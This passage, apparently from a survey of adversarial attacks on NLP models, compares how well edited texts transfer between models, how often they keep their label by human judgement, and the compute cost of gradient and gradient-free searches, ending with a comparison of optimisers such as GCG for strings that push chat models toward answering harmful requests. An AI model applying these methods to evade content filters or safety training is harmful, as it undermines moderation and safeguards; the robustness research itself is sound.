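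It is less clear that the surrogate's gradients caused the success against Perspective. DistFlip mostly misspells offensive words, and any misspelling of the same words might have lowered the scores. Gil and colleagues tested random changes on the surrogate but not on Perspective, and those changes could fall anywhere in the comment. A better control would randomly misspell the most offensive word in each comment.

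GBDA uses gradients to optimise a probability distribution over texts. A tester who lacks the target's gradients can fit the distribution to a surrogate model instead, then draw texts from it and send them to the target until one changes the label. These queries need to return only labels, and the tester can try as many variations as the query budget allows instead of relying on a single optimised text to transfer. In the paper's transfer tests, this did as well as or better than existing methods that had no access to the target's gradients.

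However, the distribution is over the surrogate's tokens, and a target model with a different tokeniser may split the same text differently. Methods that swap whole words, such as SEP-Attack, largely avoid this problem.

### When edited texts fail to transfer

Maheshwary and colleagues tested whether the texts from their label-only attack would fool models other than the one they had queried. The table shows accuracy on IMDB reviews, where all three models scored about 90% on unedited texts.

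| Texts made against | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy of the convolutional network | Accuracy of the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.1% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.6% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| Recurrent network | 80.8% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The texts almost always fooled the model they were made for but rarely fooled another. This is probably because the repair steps restore the text until it only just fools the target, which leaves it close to the target's boundary between labels. Another model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the text can easily be on the correct side of it. More thorough repair against one model may therefore make the texts less useful against others.

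Similarity between the models also seems to matter. The convolutional and recurrent networks start from the same kind of word embeddings, and texts made for one worked better on the other than on BERT.

The same attack transferred much better on SNLI. Texts made against BERT lowered the accuracy of two other entailment models from 86.0% to 53.0% and from 84.0% to 38.5%. The edited sentences average only eight words, so changing even one word is a large edit that is likely to affect any model's prediction.

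Chauhan and colleagues' candidates transferred better than TextFooler's texts, as expected, since they were generated without feedback from a target model. Those that had fooled BERT on MNLI lowered XLNet's accuracy by 36.81 points, compared with 18.14 for TextFooler's. Chauhan and colleagues say their method transfers up to 40 times better than earlier ones, but that ratio comes from a comparison with the genetic attack's weakest result. The advantage over TextFooler is usually closer to a factor of two.

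Triggers and other inserted strings transfer between models that share the weakness they exploit. The trigger "nobody", which fooled three models trained on SNLI, should work less well on a model trained on pairs in which the word is equally common under every label. Jia and Liang's AddAny strings transferred poorly, probably because the search fitted each string to one model's probabilities.

SEP-Attack's results suggest that the attack succeeds less often when the tester knows less about the target's training data. It succeeded on 93.0% of Yelp reviews against BERT, which had apparently learned from the same dataset as the surrogates. Against the two commercial services and three general-purpose language models, the rate was between 64% and 75%. Those targets also differ from BERT in size and design, so the training data may explain only part of the drop.

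## Checking that the label and the fluency survive

Most of the success rates so far count every text that changes the model's answer and passes the method's own filters. The filters are programs because asking people is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out. But when researchers have asked people, they have often contradicted the filters. Readers disagreed with the original label for about 20% of Chauhan and colleagues' entailment pairs and for more than half of TextGrad's film reviews.

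### What the automatic checks measure

The table lists four common checks, each with an edit it may accept even though the correct label has changed and an edit it may reject even though the label is the same.

| Check | What it measures | Bad edit it may accept | Good edit it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How many characters or words differ | "not worth seeing" to "now worth seeing" | A full paraphrase |
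| Sentence similarity | How close the vectors of the two texts are | "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" | A correct but rare synonym |
| Perplexity | How improbable a language model finds the text | "The plot was dull" to "The plot was good" | A misspelling that anyone can read |
| Grammar checker | How many rules the text breaks | "The plot was dull" to "The plot was good" | A correct edit to a text without capitals |

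Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a long text can hide a very odd word. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_n, it is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_n) / n).

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Suppose an edit replaces one word with another that is a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The perplexity of an eight-token sentence then rises to 119, but the perplexity of a 200-token review rises only to 52.

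Sentence similarity has the same problem, because changing one word hardly moves the vector of a long text. TextFooler therefore compares only the 15 words around each substitution. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity, according to Morris and colleagues. A version of BERT trained to compare sentences reaches 0.87. These correlations are for ordinary pairs of sentences, but an attack tries hundreds of edits and may well end up with one that the encoder misjudges.

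LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker, combines thousands of handwritten rules with some statistics. It can catch the error in "a grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler made from "a grating, emaciated flick". But TextFooler also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but looks wrong.

### Fooling the filter instead of the classifier

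Sentence encoders are also language models, so an attack may succeed because the encoder made a mistake, not the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example about two men shown in the table. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, so "Two men are sitting down" follows from it and "Two women are standing down" contradicts it. The classifier labeled both correctly, but the encoder rated the two versions as similar, so an ordinary attack would have counted the classifier's second answer as an error.

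To measure how easily this happens, Morris attacked two similarity models. The attack replaces at least three words with antonyms and succeeds if the similarity score stays above a threshold. Morris also ran a synonym attack on classifiers, using the same similarity models as filters. A good filter lets many synonym attacks through at thresholds that block most of the antonym attacks. Morris scored each filter on this from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

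The Universal Sentence Encoder scored higher than BERTScore in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. With BERT as the classifier, the scores were 0.730 and 0.590 on entailment pairs, but nearly equal, at 0.383 and 0.382, on one set of film reviews. GBDA uses BERTScore as its similarity term and follows its gradient, which probably makes it easier to find texts that BERTScore scores incorrectly.

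Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks, and Morris takes this as a sign that most published successes are real errors by the classifier. But the comparison assumes that replacing three words with antonyms always changes the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "please those who love" certain films became "displease those who hate" them, and both can be true at once.

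A more recent attack did much worse with human judges. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, combined beam search with words from a masked language model and let the search delete words. On a fact-checking task, the attack fooled an adversarially trained classifier every time, and its texts averaged 0.84 on BLEURT, a trained model of similarity. But a competition's human judges read a sample of the texts, almost all from this task and classifier, and found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

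Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model caused most of the changes in meaning and that the deletions caused most of the nonsense. BeamAttack returns the successful text with the highest BLEURT score, so the 0.84 is partly a result of that selection. In the competition's published annotations, the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, most judges thought that 318 of 680 texts (47%) kept their meaning, so BeamAttack's 7% is unusually low.

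### Stricter filters and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits by TextFooler and by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack preserved the original meaning. They avoided the usual question of how similar the two texts are because people may call sentences similar when only a few words differ. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Overall, 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors.

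They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters until people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The new filters required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the sentence vectors. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
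| Success with the original filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success with the strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, original filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, strict filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

With the strict filters, the success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points and the edits became harder to notice. Judges who had to tell edited film reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time with the original filters and 58.8% with the strict ones; guessing would give 50%.

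Nearly all of the fall in the success rate came from the similarity thresholds. Without the grammar check, the success rate on short film reviews was 11.6% instead of 10.6%. Without the sentence threshold it was 28.7%, and without the word threshold it was 52.9%.

The true share of film reviews that have a valid adversarial text probably lies between 10.6% and 86.6%. Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the accepted edits would be good, but a threshold of 0.9 probably rejects many good synonyms as well. Automatic filters alone can't narrow the range much.

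### People as attackers

If the filters are the problem, people might do better, since they understand what they are changing. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a classifier by replacing single words in IMDB film reviews. After each change, the workers saw the classifier's new confidence, and colours showed which words it relied on most.

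The workers succeeded on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, and on 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Other people rated the texts that succeeded under this constraint, and gave only 58% of them the original sentiment. If that share holds for all such texts, the workers found valid adversarial texts for about 28% of the reviews.

The programs kept the original label more often than the workers did. Raters gave the original sentiment to 93% of TextFooler's successful texts, 86% of the genetic attack's, and 82% each for BAE and particle swarm search. The workers may have changed the sentiment more often because, as in a loosely constrained search, the easiest way to change a classifier's prediction is to change the sentiment of the review itself. Among the successful texts that kept their sentiment, there was no clear difference in naturalness between the workers'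 texts and the programs'.

Mozes and colleagues emphasise that the workers needed only 10.9 queries per success, while TextFooler needed 515 and particle swarm search about 141,000. But the workers' figure excludes the queries used to colour the words, one for each word. An average IMDB review has more than 200 words, so much of the workers' advantage over TextFooler comes from not counting those queries.

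### Nine methods and 378 readers

The largest study of how people read these texts is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They ran nine word-substitution methods against sentiment classifiers on reviews from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, and put more than 3,000 original and edited texts in a questionnaire for 378 adults. It had three parts:

- Participants read five edited and five unedited texts in random order. They judged the sentiment, the grammar and the clarity of each, and whether a computer had altered it.
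- They read four more edited texts and, knowing how many words had changed, picked out the ones they suspected.
- They compared those four texts with the originals.

Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the unedited ones. They disagreed with about 11% of the labels even on unedited texts, so the edits don't account for all of the 28% disagreement on edited texts. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the unedited ones. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52% of the changed words.

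The results differed greatly between methods. Kuleshov is a greedy search, IGA is a genetic search, and FGA is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack.

| Method | Source of substitutes | Original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model, original word hidden | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model, original word hidden | 55.4% | 55.9% |
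| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model, original word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | Word embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Word embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Word embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | Word embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| No edit | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The ranking closely matches where each method gets its substitute words. For texts from BAE and CLARE, which hide the original word, people's labels were little better than guessing between two options. Labels were more accurate for BERT-Attack, which leaves the word visible and screens out known antonyms. Results for the four methods that use word embeddings were close to those for the unedited texts, and the differences were not statistically significant.

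A text can read naturally and still have the wrong label, because a replacement word can fit its context and yet reverse what the text says. People suspected BAE's texts of being altered less often than TextFooler's, but disagreed with their labels three times as often.

Participants thought that 40.6% of the edits had introduced grammatical errors, but LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the edited texts. The paper's other results on grammar are harder to believe. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less likely to suspect a text if they had noticed errors in it, and that they noticed fewer errors in heavily edited texts. The questionnaire asked whether each text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that it has no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, that would explain both results.

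The study was also limited to texts of at most 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled lightly and heavily edited texts in roughly equal numbers, with up to 40% of the words changed. People were more suspicious of the more heavily edited texts, so the 60.3% figure may not hold for the mix of texts that these methods normally produce. The number of changed words had no clear effect on whether people still chose the original label.

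None of the nine methods uses gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because the software's version didn't work with recent BERT-based models. Their ranking therefore can't show whether gradient-based methods produce better or worse texts.

### Why label checks disagree

HotFlip appears in *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful adversarial texts. The texts come from attacks on three classifiers, using twelve methods and six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abusive comments. Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched the original label for about 81% of the abusive comments and about half of the sentiment texts, or 67.6% overall.

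An abusive comment often contains more than one insult, so a single substitution may leave it abusive. The sentiment figure is more surprising, because it is far below the figures from the other two studies for the same methods:

| Study | Texts | Rating in the middle of the scale | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthana and colleagues | Film-review phrases and sentences | Counts as a changed label | 43% | 31% |
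| Asthana and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Counts as a changed label | 41% | 45% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Not possible | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Left out | 93% | 82% |

One cause is how Asthana and colleagues treat ambiguous texts. They count a positive review's label as changed if the median of its five ratings is 3, even if no rater thought it was negative. They also report no ratings for unedited texts, so it is unclear how often their crowdworkers would have disagreed with the original labels anyway. People may well rate a long review 3 whether or not it has been edited.

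Text length probably explains part of the gap between the other two studies. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". The new phrase is praise on its own, and the classifier switched its prediction to positive. But the raters in the study by Mozes and colleagues gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment score, because the rest of it was so negative. A short review has less text to offset one changed word.

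The published share of adversarial texts that keep their original label depends on the attack, but also on the length of the texts and the rule for counting ambiguous answers. That share means little unless the same raters also labeled the unedited texts.

### Language models as judges

Language models are much cheaper than human raters. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both the labels and the fluency of texts from LBA and four older label-only attacks. It rated only 28% to 38% of the edited film reviews as fluent. The share was even lower for news articles, at 10% to 14% for three of the attacks, although GPT-4o agreed with 76% to 82% of their labels. Guo and colleagues give no fluency rate for unedited texts, so GPT-4o may simply have been a strict judge.

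A model judge can also be too lenient. *YESciEval* (2025) damaged the language of answers to scientific questions and asked a small Llama model to grade them. The model's grades for undamaged answers mostly agreed with human judgement, but it graded the damaged ones too generously and sometimes made up its own criteria. A newer model would probably do better, but a judge that shares the target's weaknesses could make the same mistake as the target on the same text. Testing the judge on a sample of texts that people have already labelled would reveal some of these errors.

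Human readers don't always notice edits either. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review academic papers. Annotators with experience of academic writing had difficulty detecting synonym substitutions even when they knew someone had tampered with the text. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study of short reviews, by contrast, people found about half of the changed words. Readers of an academic paper have much more text to search, and they expect unusual vocabulary.

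### Are gradient-based texts less fluent?

The fluency of adversarial text depends on whether the search requires readable text, not on whether it uses gradients. GCG and most trigger searches use gradients and produce gibberish, but AddAny produces gibberish without them. HotFlip also uses gradients, and its few word swaps read naturally under strict synonym rules.

Judging by human labels, attacks that use gradients are not clearly worse at preserving a text's label than attacks that don't. In Asthana and colleagues' data, the share of texts that kept their label, averaged over the six datasets, was 65% for HotFlip, which uses gradients. It was 62% for TextFooler, 59% for BAE and 68% for the genetic attack, which don't use them. Each average is based on fewer than 500 texts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

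They also ran TextBugger, which misspells or replaces words, and the average was 67% with gradients and 72% without. This is a closer comparison, but the two versions came from different software packages, and only the one with gradients could replace whole words as well as characters.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, compared more kinds of attack while building a set of reliable adversarial texts. They kept a text only if it fooled three classifiers, did not differ too much from the original, and received the original label from at least four of five people. Across five tasks, they rejected an average of 93% of the successful texts from T3, which uses gradients to alter a sentence's internal representation, and 92% from CompAttack, which uses gradients to combine several kinds of word edit. They rejected similar shares from methods without gradients: 94% for TextFooler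 and 93% for the paraphraser SCPN.

Between 60% and 80% of the adversarial texts dropped out before anyone read them, because they didn't transfer or contained too many changes. Of the texts that people read, 30% to 40% failed because the readers disagreed with each other and 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label, so 30% to 50% passed. Wang and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they summarise these results by saying that around 90% of adversarial texts change the meaning or mislead people, a claim that *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats.

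A better search could still make texts worse indirectly. If the filters let through edits that change the correct label, a stronger search should find more of them. Morris and colleagues provide some evidence, because they ran the greedy and genetic searches with the same strict filters. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often, on 12.0% of film reviews against 10.6%, but used about 160 times as many queries. Its texts were no worse, with a meaning rating of 4.11 against 4.06, and judges found them slightly harder to tell from real reviews.

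Neither of those searches uses gradients, so the question is still partly open. To test it directly, researchers could run a gradient-based search and a gradient-free one with the same substitutes and filters, then have people judge the results. Perplexity can't replace the human judges. TextGrad's perplexity figures have another problem, because TextGrad returns the most ordinary of its successful texts.

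### When nobody reads the text

Whether fluency matters depends on what the text is for. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech and phishing emails must still work on human readers after getting past a filter. A phishing email full of strange synonyms may reach the inbox but fool nobody. The researchers accept that human judgement is unnecessary for systems that don't involve or affect people.

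*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects more generally to the assumption that real attackers need small or imperceptible changes, and asks researchers to specify the threat they have in mind. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who shares pirated PDFs. The readers know the file has been tampered with and don't mind, as long as they can read it. A student who wants to get past a plagiarism checker, however, needs an essay without grammatical errors.

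*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes a stricter view, accepting invalid words and broken syntax only in texts used to make a model more robust, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot such errors. Quality may matter in those texts too. Morris and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's texts to a classifier's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on unedited reviews, while adding texts from the strict version slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust.

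Label preservation matters even if nobody reads the text. Suppose a program sorts customer complaints automatically, and an edit turns a complaint about a late delivery into one about a broken product. If the program then sends it to a different department, that is correct. If the edit only makes the complaint clumsy and the program sends it to the wrong department, that is still an error.

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) uses studies with readers both to design and to evaluate an attack on content moderation, and it describes research that starts from the reader as still limited. Programs can also detect an attack by its odd wording. Asthana and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished adversarial from unedited texts with an average accuracy of about 92%. The detectors had learned from texts made by the same attack methods, so they would probably do worse against a new one.

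## What gradients gain at equal cost

Using gradients doesn't clearly make adversarial texts more or less readable, so the main reason to use them is that an attack may find more such texts for the same effort. Whether it does depends on how a study measures effort.

### Queries, passes, seconds and FLOPs

Papers count cost in four units:

- Queries are runs of the target on one text each. They matter most to someone who pays for every call to a service.
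- Passes are trips through the model, either forwards to get an answer or backwards to get a gradient.
- Seconds include everything the attack does, such as running sentence encoders and grammar checkers, which use no queries.
- FLOPs (floating-point operations) are the additions and multiplications that the computer carries out.

Howe and colleagues estimate FLOPs from the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens in the text, D:

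forward pass ≈ 2ND, backward pass ≈ 4ND.

BERT has about 110 million parameters, so a forward pass on a 200-token review takes about 44 billion operations and a backward pass about 88 billion. The table compares two ways to rank the words in such a review, assuming one token per word.

| | Deleting each word in turn | One gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 201 | Not available through a service |
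| Passes | 201 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Operations | 8.8 trillion | 0.13 trillion |

Using the gradient cuts the computation for ranking words by a factor of 67, but the attack's total computation falls much less because it still has to test substitutes. In the earlier example, TextFooler needed at most 1,201 queries to try 50 candidates for each of 20 words in a 200-word review. With gradient ranking, that maximum would fall to the equivalent of 1,003 queries, a saving of 16%.

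Running time depends on the hardware, the service and the code. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reports that one attack took 0.03 seconds per IMDB review against a downloadable model and 134 seconds against an online service. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG on the same graphics processor with the same settings. Both reached about the same loss, but one took about 60 minutes per run and the other 149.

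Measuring attack effort in FLOPs rather than search rounds can change how models rank in robustness. Howe and colleagues found that fooling Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of search rounds. Each round takes more FLOPs on a larger model, so the larger models look more robust when effort is measured in FLOPs.

Which method does better can depend on the size of the compute budget as well as the unit used to measure it. Howe and colleagues describe the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ) for a success rate ρ, as a constant times the attack's compute raised to some power. Suppose that at a given budget one method succeeds on 50% of texts (even odds) and has a power of 0.5, while another succeeds on 33% (odds of one to two) and has a power of 1. With 16 times the compute, the first succeeds on 80% and the second on 89%.

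### Misspelling the important words

Li and colleagues' TextBugger has a version that uses gradients and a version that doesn't. They differ only in how they find the important words. The version with gradients ranks words by how fast the correct label's score changes with each word. The version without gradients first runs the model on each sentence separately and drops any sentence whose label differs from the whole text's. It then starts with the sentence that has the highest score for the correct label, and ranks its words by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's score.

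Both versions then try five edits on each word:

- put a space inside it;
- delete a letter;
- swap two neighbouring letters;
- replace a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard;
- replace the whole word with a near neighbour in embedding space.

Both versions of the attack keep the edit that lowers the correct label's score the most, then move on to the next word. Even the version with gradients has to run the target model on every candidate edit.

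With gradients, TextBugger succeeded on 87% to 95% of IMDB reviews against three classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained. Without them, it succeeded on 66% to 100% against nine online services and one downloaded model. Li and colleagues never ran both versions on the same target, so the effect of gradients can't be measured from these ranges. Still, an attack without gradients can succeed on nearly every text.

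A more informative comparison in the same paper shows that access to gradients was not enough to make an attack effective. Li and colleagues also tested two attacks that use the gradient to move the word embeddings and then round to the nearest words. These succeeded on 24% to 41% of texts, while TextBugger succeeded on 80% to 95% against the same classifiers with the same access. Part of the gap probably comes from TextBugger's misspellings, which the other two attacks can't make.

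DeepWordBug also misspells important words, but it assumes no access to gradients. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) instead measure each word's effect on the model's score by replacing each word in turn with the "unknown" token and querying the target. Word-based models of the time used this token for any word outside their vocabulary.

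Two other scores follow the order in which a recurrent network reads. For "dull" in "The plot was dull and the acting poor", the first score compares the model's output on "The plot was dull" with its output on "The plot was". The second compares the outputs on "dull and the acting poor" and "and the acting poor". A weighted sum of the two scores accounts for the text on both sides of the word.

Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce the first of these scores for every word in one forward pass. This works only for someone who can read the network's output after each word. Through an ordinary service, the same method takes one query per word.

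Across eight datasets, DeepWordBug lowered accuracy by an average of 68% on a word-based recurrent network and 48% on a character-based convolutional network. Gao and colleagues report that it fooled two recurrent networks more successfully than random choice or a baseline with access to gradients.

One likely reason the method with less access did better is that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, whereas a misspelling moves a word all the way to the "unknown" embedding. Replacing each word with "unknown" measures the effect of that move exactly and takes only eight queries for an eight-word sentence. A gradient estimate saves many more queries when there are many options to compare, such as the 240,000 swaps HotFlip ranks for the same sentence.

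### Changing only the ranking

Yoo and Qi isolated the effect of the ranking by replacing TextFooler's word ranking with a gradient-based one and keeping the rest of the attack unchanged. They scored the importance of word i by summing the absolute values of the entries in g_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding. When the model split a word into several tokens, they averaged over the tokens.

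A2T (Attacking to Training) is designed to be fast enough to use during training. It combines gradient ranking with a sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's. The table shows how long each attack took on 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT as the target.

| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 |
| A2T | 5,988 |

The new ranking cut the time by 49%, much more than the 16% in the example above. Yoo and Qi don't report success rates alongside these times, so it is unclear whether the faster version found as many adversarial texts. They cite an earlier comparison of search methods by Yoo, Morris and colleagues, in which gradient ranking was the fastest search and had a competitive success rate. In that comparison, even random order did almost as well as deletion on short film reviews, so a better ranking mainly saves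 time on them.

The further drop to 5,988 seconds can't all come from the smaller encoder. A2T also has stricter filters, and it succeeded on 42.9% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler.

A2T makes adversarial training much more practical. Yoo and Qi trained BERT for one epoch (one run through the training data) on ordinary texts, then for three more with adversarial texts added. Before each of those three epochs, they made new adversarial texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. For the 20,000 IMDB training reviews, that means 4,000 successful attacks each time. At the speeds in the table, even 4,000 attempts would take about 6.7 hours with A2T and 19 hours with TextFooler.

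The next table shows the success rates of five attacks on BERT, in percent, before and after training on A2T's texts.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
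| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Training with A2T protected BERT well against A2T itself. Against the other attacks, it helped a good deal on IMDB but very little on short film reviews and SNLI. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI. Training with a version of A2T that takes its substitutes from a masked language model lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of these substitutes changed the meaning of the training texts, so that their labels were no longer correct.

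Training on back-translated IMDB reviews gave some of the protection without an attack, lowering A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%. Yoo and Qi didn't train a model on texts from the slower TextFooler, so their results don't show whether the extra hours would have made the model more robust.

Their results also show why a tester should run a new search after retraining a model. The retrained BERT correctly classified 94% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the original BERT, but a new TextFooler search against it succeeded on 66% of texts.

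### Whole attacks on the same sentences

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad, which uses gradients to optimise which positions it changes and which substitutes it inserts, with several other attacks on BERT. The table shows their results for film-review sentences, ordered by average time per text.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 82.8% | 431.4 | 1.03 |
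| BAE | No | 86.6% | 286.6 | 1.15 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.4% | 410.7 | 1.69 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 266.4 | 3.65 |
| BBA | No | 86.0% | 421.0 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 314.0 | 11.44 |

TextGrad had the highest success rate and the lowest perplexity but took about 3.5 times as long as TextFooler. The two slowest attacks were GBDA, which uses gradients, and BBA, which doesn't. BBA uses Bayesian optimisation, choosing its next queries by fitting a statistical model to the results of earlier ones, which saves queries but takes time.

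Counting passes through the target model, TextGrad uses more than eleven times as much of the target's computation as TextFooler. Its 20 rounds with 20 texts each take 400 forward and 400 backward passes, about as much computation as 1,200 queries. Hou and colleagues report an average of 1.6 to 1.8 restarts, which brings the total to the equivalent of at least 1,900 queries. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for similar reviews in its own paper. The gap in seconds is probably smaller because a graphics processor can run TextGrad's 20 texts together and TextFooler also spends time on its filters.

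The attacks in the table also use different substitutes. To compare searches more fairly, Hou and colleagues used TextGrad's method of proposing substitutes in both HotFlip and a greedy search without gradients. The table shows the success rates against BERT.

| Texts | HotFlip | Greedy search without gradients | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 56.1% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 54.4% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
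| RTE (entailment) | 45.5% | 60.7% | 71.9% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 48.1% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| AG News | 49.3% | 60.4% | 74.5% |

The order was the same on RoBERTa and ALBERT. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, TextGrad beat the greedy search by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, and the greedy search beat HotFlip. The attacks that use gradients therefore came first and last, probably because HotFlip relies on its rough estimates while TextGrad tests its finished texts on the target.

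Some of TextGrad's lead over the greedy search comes from restarts, which give it extra attempts. Without them, the lead shrinks from 5.7 to 2.5 points on film-review sentences and from 14.2 to 8.5 on news articles. Repeating a greedy search would only give the same result, but a beam search, which Hou and colleagues didn't include, could have used the extra computation.

TextGrad may not need all 20 rounds. Hou and colleagues say that five rounds were enough to beat the best attack without gradients on every dataset. Five rounds would take the equivalent of about 300 queries per start, compared with the 2,000 queries they allowed the other attacks. But the claim can't be right for news articles, because in their own results BBA succeeded on 74.7% of the articles and TextGrad on 74.5%, even with 20 rounds.

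A higher success rate is also less useful if the extra successes have the wrong label. People disagreed with the original label for more than half of TextGrad's film-review texts. The greedy search used the same substitutes, so its texts may have the same problem, but a stronger search has more chances to find a substitute that reverses a review's verdict.

### Searching for a string to add

Howe and colleagues compared attacks that add tokens to the end of a text, with no rules about synonyms or grammar. Their simplest attack, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens and runs the model. If the label stays the same, it replaces all ten with new random ones and tries again, up to 1,280 times.

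On the IMDB, spam and password tasks, GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, ran for ten rounds with 128 candidates each. It therefore tested 1,280 texts, the same number as RandomToken's limit. With the gradients included, its total computation was equal to about 1,310 forward passes, so the two attacks had nearly equal budgets. On the other three tasks, GCG ran for only two rounds and tested 256 texts, a fifth of RandomToken's limit.

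Howe and colleagues treat RandomToken as the weaker attack, though they plot its success rates without giving numbers. Their training experiments support this ranking. Training small models on RandomToken's texts lowered GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Training on GCG's texts protected models much better.

Howe and colleagues also tried BEAST, which builds a 25-token string one token at a time without gradients. At each step it keeps the seven best strings so far and tries seven continuations of each, so it tests about 25 × 49 = 1,225 texts. They describe BEAST as weaker than GCG, although it adds more than twice as many tokens. BEAST takes its continuations from a small language model, which makes the text more ordinary but restricts the search.

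The comparison with RandomToken doesn't isolate the value of the gradient, because GCG also keeps its best string and improves it one token at a time, while RandomToken starts over after each failure. Comparing GCG with a search that keeps its best string but chooses swaps at random would separate the benefit of the gradient from that of building on earlier progress.

### Fourteen optimisers with the same compute limit

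The software library TROPT includes such a search, called RAL. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it in June 2026 alongside 13 other methods on four open-weight chat models. Each method had to find 20 tokens that made a chosen answer to a harmful request more probable. Each run could use at most 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly as many as one GCG run uses with its original settings.

The test covered 15 requests with three random starting points on each of the four models, for 180 tasks in total. For each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks.

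| Method | Uses gradients | Average rank | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
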